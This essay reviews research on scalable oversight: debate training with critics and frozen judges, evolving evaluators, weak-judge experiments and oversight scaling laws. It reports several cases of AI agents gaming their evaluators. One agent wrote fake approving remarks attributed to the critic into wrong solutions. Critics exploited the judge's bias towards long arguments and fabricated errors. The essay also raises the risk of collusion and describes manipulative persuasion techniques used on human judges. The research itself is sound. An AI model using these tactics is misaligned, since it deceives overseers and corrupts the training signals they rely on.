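The results support the league's central idea that an evaluator should change as the agent does, but they are weaker evidence that it can do so indefinitely. Wolf and colleagues stopped after four rounds with an agent of fixed size. In Li and colleagues' main experiments, a 27-billion-parameter judge scored a 4-billion-parameter agent. The evolving system also beat fixed criteria when the agent and judge both had about 8 billion parameters, by 65.7 to 62.8 on role play, which suggests that the evaluator doesn't need to be much larger than the agent. But no experiment tested the situation Bricman had in mind, in which the agent keeps growing more capable.

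Bricman also assumed that an agent can learn only from an evaluator that is slightly ahead. The Hacker and Auditor offer a rough test of this. Test gaming in the final agent was 24.1% with three Hacker updates per Auditor update, 18.4% with five, and 22.2% with ten. The balance matters, but all three settings did better than retraining the reward model, so the workable range wasn't very narrow, at least in this game.

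Bricman's proposal to label everything the agent writes as bad does look wrong. When Beigi and colleagues stopped filtering the Hacker's answers before using them as bad examples, test gaming rose from 18.4% to 27.9%. An ordinary agent produces more good work than the Hacker, which was trained to find exploits, so labeling everything the agent writes as bad would probably do more harm.

The assumption that even a brief lead for the agent is catastrophic remains untested, because none of these agents could have used a lead to make its advantage permanent. Wolf's agents did suffer lasting damage after gaming their reward model, and restarting them prevented it. This gives some support to Bricman's fallback of restoring an earlier version, provided developers notice the problem in time. None of these experiments tried the look-ahead that is meant to keep the evaluator in front of the agent.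 Their evaluators learned from past attacks, made either by the agent itself or by a Hacker trained to attack.

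## Does a trained critic keep the judge reliable?

Retraining an evaluator requires a steady supply of correct verdicts. Training a critic instead might remove that need. Developers leave the judge unchanged and train a critic to oppose the agent, rewarding the critic when it persuades the judge to reject the agent's answers. Debate theory supports this idea, but until recently there was little evidence about what happens when both debaters are capable language models that learn from the judge's verdicts.

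### A frozen judge and two players

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran this experiment at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. The agent was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the researchers never updated. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The agent's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

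Each debate has three steps:

1. The agent reasons in private, then shows a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the visible solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads everything visible and decides whether the agent's final answer is right. It votes eight times. The agent's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r.

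If six of the eight votes go to the agent, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other. A single model plays both roles under different instructions and learns from both. Training penalizes critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explain that developers would keep only the agent's first answer after training. The critic therefore doesn't have to be honest, as long as its attacks improve those answers.

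The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. The baseline was ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge saw the agent's solution without a critique. In the RLVR run, an answer key supplied the reward, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve. In the other runs, the researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

### A slightly higher peak that lasts

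| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge who hears a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Replacing the judge with an answer key raised the peak by 4.67 percentage points, and adding a critic raised it by 2.11. The critic therefore recovered 45% of the gap:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 0.45

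That percentage is uncertain because the upper limit comes from a single run. If the true RLVR peak were 75.9%, the lower end of its confidence interval, the same gain would be 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. Their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although those attempts mostly succeed or fail together.

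The more important difference came after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, accuracy fell while the agent's reward kept rising. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient also declined steadily, so its verdicts became less informative. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak.

A developer with an answer key could stop training the baseline when its accuracy peaks and lose only about two points compared with debate, but that developer wouldn't need the judge. Without an answer key, the developer sees only the reward, which keeps rising after accuracy has begun to fall. If accuracy peaks at 73% after 300 steps and falls to 60% by step 1,000, the developer can't tell from the reward that training should stop at step 300. If accuracy instead levels off at 75%, stopping late wastes computing power but doesn't damage the agent.

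The baseline agent gamed the judge partly by writing approving remarks into its solutions, as if they came from the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile, in order, during the day, and the secretary always types the top letter. By lunchtime letter 8 is finished, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The agent assumed that the secretary would type letter 9 first after lunch, counted the subsets of the first seven letters and answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have finished letter 9 already, or it may arrive after she has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders instead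 of one, which brings the total to 704. The agent followed its wrong answer with imaginary comments from the critic, here named Bob, such as "Bob can't find flaws". The judge accepted the solution.

In a debate run, by contrast, the agent minimised an expression by assuming that a sum could be as low as about 3.62. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that three positive numbers couldn't produce that sum under the problem's conditions. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed. Critics also objected to correct solutions, sometimes by quibbling over whether a problem involved real or complex numbers, but these objections rarely won a majority of the votes.

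The comparison is weakened by the possibility that slower learning alone delayed the gaming. To keep the two players stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the agent's solutions. Slower learning probably isn't the whole explanation, because accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and the agent's late solutions didn't contain the baseline's fake comments. A baseline with the same learning rate and the same number of training examples would show how much of the delay comes from the critic.

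Kenton and colleagues also tried two simpler remedies without a critic. When the judge saw two solutions and the better one was rewarded, the agent learned to game the judge faster. When the agent had to write in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell more steeply than in the baseline.

### A weaker judge and players told to mislead

To test whether debate would help a judge that could hardly solve the problems, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The agent then began gaming the judge sooner. Adding a critic slowed the gaming, and letting the agent write a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, the weakened judge trained an agent almost as accurate as the one the standard judge trained with only a critic. In preliminary tests, a rebuttal didn't help the standard judge, whose verdicts were already reliable.

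Debate kept the judge's verdicts stable, but the exchanges don't look much like a careful search for errors. The critic invented quotations and claimed that the agent had misread the problem, and the agent replied with capital letters and accusations. Even so, the rebuttal round left the judge paying more attention to the mathematics. The researchers don't have a detailed explanation for the stability.

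In another test, the agent's instructions were to give a convincing wrong answer. Accuracy was much lower at first, but training brought it back to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. A wrong answer earned reward only if it fooled the judge, which was apparently harder than solving the problem. The baseline agent then began to game the judge, while debate again kept the verdicts more reliable.

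The researchers also paired the weakened judge with a critic told to argue for the wrong verdict. The critic fabricated arithmetic errors throughout training, which made the judge less reliable. The agent's peak accuracy was still about the same as in ordinary debate.

These tests show that rewards can override an instruction. Kenton and colleagues call them a relatively mild stress test, because an aim the agent learned in earlier training might be much harder to remove. Debate also depends on both players trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned systems could collude to fool the judge, so they propose starting with models that don't yet collude.

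### Does the critic have to train too?

In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, ordinary models used as critics without training did no better than the baseline and sometimes did worse. The team concluded that the agent and critic must train together, although using an untrained critic could save effort.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, found no such need in a cheaper experiment. Instead of training models, its researchers used best-of-n sampling for both players. They sampled many solutions and critiques from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and selected the ones that did best with a weaker judge.

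Suppose the judge rates solution X three times, each time after reading a different critique, and gives it a 90%, 90% and 30% chance of being right. Solution Y gets 70%, 60% and 50%. If the critic picks a critique at random, X averages 70% and Y averages 60%, so the agent submits X. If the critic picks the most damaging critique, X falls to 30% and Y to 50%, so the agent submits Y. A stronger critic can therefore change which solution the agent submits, ideally in favour of one without a serious flaw.

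The main experiments covered 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. For each problem, the researchers sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and $500 per problem.

Without a critic, selecting the programs that the judge liked best lowered accuracy, even though the selected programs won more often. Adding a critic prevented this drop and also reduced gaming on the proofs. But choosing the most damaging of ten critiques was no better than using a random one, within the margin of error. A rebuttal helped with programming and the puzzles but hurt on the proofs, where the agent gained more from using the same number of tokens for its own reasoning.

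Unlike training, best-of-n sampling treats each problem separately, so the agent can't learn a trick on one problem and use it on the next. When Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained on only a fifth of their problems, the ability to win the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They think this is because a judge has similar weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. An untrained critic probably has consistent weaknesses too, and an agent could learn to exploit them over thousands of attempts.

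Arcadia Alignment doesn't rule out that critic training helps. Its estimates become noisier as the critic selects more strongly, so a small benefit could go unnoticed. It also turned off private reasoning for the debaters and limited the judge to a one-word verdict. Its critics often raised several false objections before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

But the critic may not have to keep improving for as long as the agent trains. Kenton and colleagues matched versions of each player against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training, and the agent at about 40%. If so, a critic might only need to train until it has learned the agent's habits, at least when the agent has also nearly stopped improving.

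### Knowing the answer and convincing the judge

The critic in these debates could have been more useful. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues gave the critic an answer key during training and had it assess solutions from a frozen agent. When they rewarded it for classifying each solution correctly, it learned to do this reasonably well, but when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade, or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

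This limits how much a more capable critic can help. If the critic detects that −2 doesn't solve the original equation but can't convince the judge, it doesn't make the agent's reward more accurate. The experiment was also harder than ordinary debate in one respect, because the critic had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

In ordinary debate, the critic is rewarded as much for getting the judge to reject a correct answer as for exposing a wrong one, so it has no reason to defend a correct solution. At first, the critic often followed its instructions to confirm correct work. By the end of training, it rarely conceded anything, and critics with more combative instructions ended up behaving the same way.

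### When the critic games the judge

The main caveat to the Google DeepMind result is that it depends on keeping critiques short. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the agent's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead the players to game the judge unless developers restrict them.

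The collapse makes sense, because a critic that can persuade the judge to reject 95% of both right and wrong answers reduces Youden's J to zero. The agent then can't learn anything useful from the verdicts.

Word limits worked up to 150 words, though at that length the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. But some errors take more than 150 words to explain. A tight limit also favours assertions over explanations, because saying "this step is unjustified" takes fewer words than explaining why. Developers without an answer key would notice if the critic won nearly every debate, since they can see its reward, but they would find it harder to notice if it made the judge reject an extra tenth of the right answers.

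At about the same time, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, ran a similar experiment and saw the judge get worse.

| | Google DeepMind | MATS team |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | A private set similar to a US maths competition | Harder questions from MATH, a public benchmark |
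| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or very roughly 575 words |
| Debate runs | Four in the main comparison | One for each setup shown |
| Agent's accuracy | Rose, then held | Rose |
| Judge's reliability | Stable for much longer than in the baseline | Fell |

The MATS team's critic learned to condemn every solution harshly. In a longer debate format in which it spoke twice, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in its final turn, when the agent could no longer reply. The weaker judge's agreement with the truth dropped sharply after about 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge, the same Qwen model as the debaters, declined in the same way but more slowly.

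The agent's accuracy nevertheless kept rising. A judge that accepts only 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones rejects most good work, but a right answer is still three times as likely as a wrong one to earn reward. J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.20, so the agent can still learn from the judge's decisions. A judge can therefore become much less reliable before it stops being useful for training. Developers who evaluate a debate protocol only by the agent's accuracy may be late to notice that the judge has become less reliable.

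Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes largely to task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most MATH problems and judge the answers, which they think is why the other team capped the model's reasoning at 768 tokens. Some of Qwen's gain in accuracy may therefore have come from learning to reason well within that limit. The Gemini model started with more to learn about both solving and criticising.

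That difference probably affects how much the agent improves, and a critic with few real errors to find has more reason to invent some. But it doesn't fully explain the judge's decline. Google DeepMind's critics also dominated the judge when they could write at length, despite the harder problems and more capable models. The MATS team blamed the rules, under which the critic gains only from rejection and has the last word. The main Google DeepMind debates had both of these rules too, so the length of the critiques is the more likely explanation. Running the Qwen debates with a 100-word limit would be a simple way to test this.

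Another way to stop a critic from winning with rhetoric is to check its claims. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic has to name one specific fault, such as a false statement in a biography or an input that makes a program fail, and an outside check determines whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the agent gets 0. If it isn't, the rewards are reversed. Because the reward depends on the check, harsh language doesn't increase it.

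An agent with 8 billion parameters trained in this way wrote eight-sentence biographies in which 88.9% of the facts were correct. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. The method also had the best average programming results of those compared, and trained critics were more effective than fixed ones. This supports training the critic, but in a setting where an outside check, which neither player can influence by argument, replaces the unreliable judge used in debate.

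### Errors the judge misses and errors the judge makes

Whether a critic helps may depend on the judge's flaws. A 2025 experiment tested this by giving simulated judges known flaws. The task was based on Codenames, a party game where one player gives a one-word clue and another guesses which words on a board it refers to. The agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, had to write clues for six good words while avoiding four bad ones. A fixed program guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue and stopped at the first bad word. The true score was the number of good words guessed before that.

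One simulated judge overlooked two of the bad words. Another considered all four but underestimated how similar two of them were to the clue. The researchers trained the agent under three arrangements:

- The judge estimated the score from the clue alone.
- The agent also listed the words it was aiming for, and the judge checked the list without hearing an opponent, as in consultancy.
- A trained critic named bad words that the program might guess too early, and the judge checked those objections.

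To make gaming more likely, the researchers also rewarded the agent for misleading the judge. Its average true scores were then:

| The judge's flaw | Clue alone | Agent lists its words | Critic raises objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks two bad words | 1.73 | 2.35 | 2.87 |
| Underestimates two bad words | 1.46 | 2.38 | 2.40 |

The critic helped the judge that overlooked words, because naming a word made the judge consider it. It made almost no difference for the judge that misjudged similarity, since that judge looked at the same word and still got it wrong. Listing the target words accounted for nearly all of that judge's improvement.

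The pattern is a clear example of what a critic can and can't repair, but it isn't a finding about real judges, because the experimenters designed the flaws so that each protocol either covered a flaw completely or didn't address it. The bias towards long critiques at Google DeepMind is the same kind of flaw as the second judge's, because a critic has no reason to warn the judge about a bias that helps the critic win.

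An earlier training experiment also suggests that some of debate's benefit comes from supplying information. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories. Two debaters each defended an assigned answer, only one of which was right. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, couldn't read the stories except for passages the debaters quoted.

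Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no clear improvement. After training, the debaters also quoted almost twice as much of the story. But the opponents' replies to each other seemed to matter little. Across the training checkpoints, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading arguments for both sides from consultants who hadn't seen each other's work. The judge was also as accurate after single-round debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-round debates.

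So the judge benefited mainly from seeing evidence for both answers, which is valuable when the debaters have a text that the judge lacks. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the judge could see the whole problem, and the critic had to contribute reasoning instead of quotations. The two experiments also measured different things. Arnesen and colleagues found that debates helped the judge choose between two given answers, whereas Kenton and colleagues found that debate training taught an agent to produce better ones.

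### A protocol that small models failed to learn

In theory, prover-estimator debate avoids obfuscated arguments because the estimator only gives probabilities for the prover's subclaims and doesn't have to locate errors. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to debate this way, but the models learned almost nothing.

The experiments used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and questions about long stories. A larger model took the human's place and checked the last subclaim of each debate. The estimator learned from these checks to give better probabilities, while the prover earned reward for finding the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers.

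In the runs with the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. The larger models showed no lasting improvement over this. The provers often struggled to write subclaims that followed from the original claim. In one sample debate, the estimator's probabilities all stayed near 50%, even though it had access to the full story.

Guan and Hou interpret this as a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. Their results show that a proof about optimal play doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. But the prover barely changed, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the incentives would affect stronger models. The estimator also learned from checked labels, whereas in the original protocol its reward is the opposite of the prover's. The debates were shallow, and none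 of them tested obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou acknowledge that small models and limited computing power probably contributed to the failure.

### Tasks without an answer key

For mathematics, there is good evidence that a trained critic can keep a weaker, frozen judge useful for longer, provided the critiques are short, but it comes from one team and one private set of problems. The evidence for programming is less direct. Arcadia Alignment selected among finished programs without training anything, and *RLAC* used outside checks instead of a judge's opinion. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on code and logic puzzles without training anything, and it cautions against assuming that its results extend to fuzzier tasks.

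Brown-Cohen and Kenton ultimately want to use debate for work such as open-ended research, good writing and code that other people can maintain. Critics may find the judge easier to game on these tasks than in mathematics, where the judge can check an objection by doing the algebra. If a critic complains that an essay lacks depth, the judge has much less to check, and the critic can make the same complaint about almost any essay.

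Testing debate on mathematics may also make it look less useful than it is. The Google DeepMind judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a flawed solution can still end with the right answer. So even after the critic found a mistake, the judge might have to solve the problem itself. But a fatal flaw can be reason enough to reject a research plan, so the judge of a plan may only need to confirm that the flaw is real.

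Developers could also reward the critic for helping the agent improve rather than for winning. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a critic that earns reward only if it identifies a real weakness, the agent acts on the feedback and the revision improves on that point. The agent and critic take turns learning, so the feedback can stay within what the agent can use. The critic gains nothing by attacking work that the agent can't improve. But an evaluator still has to decide whether the weakness was real and the revision better, and the agent and critic could learn to game that evaluator together.

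It is also difficult to measure whether a trained critic keeps the judge reliable, because the agent may fool the model used to check the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training a smaller agent and judge, and treating a more powerful model's judgments as correct. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, however, the agent's tricks also fooled the gold-standard model. If a more powerful model rated essays from debate training highly, the critic might have kept the judge reliable, or the agent might have learned a style that persuades both the judge and the more powerful model.

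## How much weaker than the agent can a checker be?

An oversight league needs an evaluator that stays ahead of the agent, whereas debate theory allows a judge that is far behind it. The two sides differ partly over what a checker has to be good at. A checker might need one of three things:

- It might have to be more capable than the agent overall.
- It might only have to be better at spotting bad work than the agent is at passing it off as good, even if it could never produce the work itself.
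- It might only have to be good enough to test what a capable critic points out.

Suppose an agent solves 90 of 100 competition problems and a judge solves only 40. The judge may still recognise most wrong solutions. If it can't, a critic can point out the faulty line so that the judge has only one step to check. But informed oversight requires the judge to have all the relevant knowledge that the agent has, and neither the judge's ability to recognise errors nor the critic's help guarantees that.

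### When checking is easier than producing

A checker can test a proposed factor of a 600-digit number with one division, even though finding the factor may be infeasible. Similarly, it can add up the stages of a delivery route to see whether the route is shorter than 100 km, however long the agent took to find it. But if the agent claims that no shorter route exists, the checker has to rule out all the others, which can be as hard as finding the shortest one.

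Some checks repeat the agent's work. Without a debater's help, a judge needs 1,023 additions to check the total of 1,024 numbers, as many as the agent needed to produce it. The only sure way to check a research plan may be to carry it out.

Language models seem to be better at checking solutions than producing them. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, models that solved 60% to 74% of programming problems and logic puzzles were 76% to 91% accurate at classifying solutions as right or wrong. Guessing helps with classification, since a model that solves 70% of problems and calls all its solutions right is 70% accurate. The models beat that baseline, but not by a huge margin.

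Checking becomes much easier with an answer key. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave 16 small models a question, the correct answer and another model's solution, and asked whether the solution was right. The best judge, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, was 89.6% accurate, and a model with 4 billion parameters reached 87.8%. The judges mostly had to compare two answers, so these figures are weak evidence of how small a judge can be without a key.

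The same experiments suggest that checking involves several skills. The top judges were right 92% to 97% of the time in mathematics but only 76% to 80% on a test of everyday common sense. Phi-4 ranked first at deciding whether answers were correct but ninth at scoring conversations on a five-point scale, which Laddha and colleagues measured by agreement with two much larger models. The length of a judge's reasoning also mattered on some tasks. On questions about what a pronoun referred to, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 71% to 95% when it could reason at length instead of answering in ten tokens.

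### What a 400-point gap costs

Elo ratings, best known from chess, convert a gap in ability into expected results. If one side is D points behind, it should win this share of games:

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

That is 24% at a gap of 200 points, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. They give each model one rating for general ability and another for skill at the oversight game. Skill at the game stays flat while a model is too weak to do the task at all, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once the model has mastered the task.

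They tested this pattern on a modified version of Nim, a game in which players take objects from piles, and then applied it to four oversight games. With the overseer 400 general points behind, the success rates were:

| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden opponents | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, about flaws hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

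Three of the four figures are close to the 9% that the formula gives for an ordinary contest at this gap. Debate is the exception, which supports the idea that some oversight methods require much less ability from the overseer than others. But the overseer still failed almost half the time in debate, and Engels and colleagues found that all four success rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger.

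The figures are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the overseer's role gives it a 300-point advantage, so that it wins half the time against a model 300 points stronger. A single 400-point step then succeeds 36% of the time. With two 200-point steps, each succeeds 64% of the time and both succeed 41% of the time. With four 100-point steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, but all four succeed only 33% of the time. If the role gave no advantage, splitting the 400-point step in two would lower the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

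The levelling-off also matters because once a checker has mastered its task, further gains in the agent's general ability need not make the checker less effective. A correct proof checker is the extreme case, since it has almost no general ability and still can't accept a false proof. These four games at least have winners, but most oversight tasks have no level of mastery that anyone can identify.

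### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments from 2024 that tested whether debate helps a judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues had strong models debate about texts that the judges couldn't read. The debates helped weaker judges, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues then tried tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

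Elasky and colleagues studied what separates the successes from the failures when nobody hides anything from the judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles that require working out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. A stronger model wrote a solution, and the same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. Both could then add speeches before a weaker model gave the verdict. They compared this with consultancy, in which the stronger model defended its own solution without a critic.

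| Task | Stronger model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 points |

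Of the five differences, only the three larger gains were statistically significant. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the largest Qwen pairing shrank to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable estimate.

The judge's ability to solve the problems doesn't explain the pattern. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight and still benefited, while gpt-oss-20B solved more than half of its programming problems and didn't. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them doesn't explain it either, since all five stronger models had that advantage.

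Two other conditions did separate the successful pairings from the unsuccessful ones. First, the critic had to be better at classifying solutions than the judge was when it read the solution alone. In the two unsuccessful pairings, critic and judge were about equally good. Second, the judge had to check the critic's objection instead of summarizing it. In the successful pairings, 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed included such checking. For gpt-oss-20B, the share fell from 67% to 82% without a critic to 16% to 31% with one, apparently because the critic gave this judge a reason to stop checking.

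When debate worked, it helped mainly by reducing how often judges accepted wrong solutions. The false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and the false negative rate hardly changed. For training, reducing false positives is more useful than reducing false negatives.

Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, so they call the link to the critic's advantage a hypothesis. Both conditions were met in all three successes and neither was met in the two failures, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough. Logic puzzles and programming also differ in difficulty, which makes it hard to separate the effects of these two conditions from those of broader differences in capability.

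### One critique or a whole debate?

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, judges who read only that statement gave the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate 94% to 99% of the time.

In a June 2026 update, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics and reported all the formats side by side. These are the judges' macro-F1 scores, in percent:

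| Task and models | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic, Opus | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code, larger Qwen pair | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code, gpt-oss | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code, smaller Qwen pair | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths, larger Qwen pair | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
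| Maths, gpt-oss | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths, smaller Qwen pair | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

The update counts five successes in eight pairings, including gpt-oss in mathematics, where debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points. But the gpt-oss judge did just as well when it read the solution with no speeches, so the gap arose because consultancy made the judge worse. Ordinary RLAIF usually shows the judge an answer without a long defence of it, so the first column is the fairer comparison. By that standard, debate helped in four pairings.

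A reader of the update objected that macro-F1 can favour debate just because debate makes the judge reject answers more often. In response, Elasky and colleagues calculated the score that random verdicts with the same acceptance rate would get. For the larger Qwen pair on code, this was 49.8% for debate and 48.7% for consultancy, so the effect accounts for about one point of the 14-point gap. Youden's J, which is zero for any judge who guesses, also improved significantly in all five pairings they count as successes.

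The same reader also objected that this was less a debate than a grader with some help, since the critic was free to agree with the solution and had no reward for winning. This objection is harder to answer. The judges also relied heavily on the critic. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Problems that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, but Elasky and colleagues say that much of the benefit likely comes from the judge "rubber stamping" a better classifier.

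A judge that copies an honest critic can be very weak and still give good verdicts. But if training rewards the critic for winning, as it did in Google DeepMind's debates, the critic objects to almost everything, and a judge that copies it rejects right and wrong answers alike. So the judge needs to be able to tell a real fault from an invented one, and these experiments don't measure how much ability that takes.

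### People and AI models as judges

The judge may also start with a wrong belief. Carro and colleagues studied this with 507 people and a range of AI models. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true and a false statement, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers balanced the groups of people so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

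| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Another group of people questioned a single consultant, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The people who saw a debate happened to start ten points lower, so the difference of about nine points in final accuracy is a better guide to the effect of debate than their 16-point rise.

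Most of the AI judges ended far more accurate than the people, although the paper's title makes them sound worse. The models had probably seen the facts in training and had little left to learn, whereas the people ended not far above the 50% expected from guessing. To study correction, Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to hold a false belief. The results varied widely, with Claude Sonnet 4 going from 13% correct to 8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 4% to 20%. It's hard to say what this measures, since a model may keep the false belief because it was instructed to.

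The results are at least consistent with those of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues in 2024. Debate lowered accuracy for small open models, which may be too weak to evaluate the arguments, and perhaps for Claude Sonnet 4, which may be too close in ability to the debaters. People don't fit neatly on this scale of ability. They presumably knew the least about these topics but still benefited from debate, and a person can know little about a subject and still follow an argument about it.

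Verdicts were more often correct when people were confident in them. Carro and colleagues pooled the people who judged alone with those who later deliberated in groups, and found that accuracy after the debate was 61.3% overall and 74% among verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Developers could use only the confident verdicts as rewards, but an agent in training might then learn to make the judge feel certain.

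### Arguments that exploit the judge

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a manipulative style could sway people even with an opponent present. Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story and chose which of two suspects was the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used one of four techniques: padding its speeches, adding professional-sounding jargon, arguing with logical fallacies, or introducing information early to anchor the reader's judgment. That side accused the real culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others.

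The techniques shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding, but none was statistically significant. The researchers had screened the debates with six AI judges and kept only those in which the technique changed at least one judge's verdict in the intended direction, so an average manipulative argument might have less effect. But training an agent on people's verdicts would also select for arguments that change verdicts, and on a much larger scale.

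Only 30% of the participants correctly identified which side was using such a technique. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so recognising manipulation may offer some protection. People whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Neither comparison proves that training judges in these habits would help, because more careful readers may have done better anyway.

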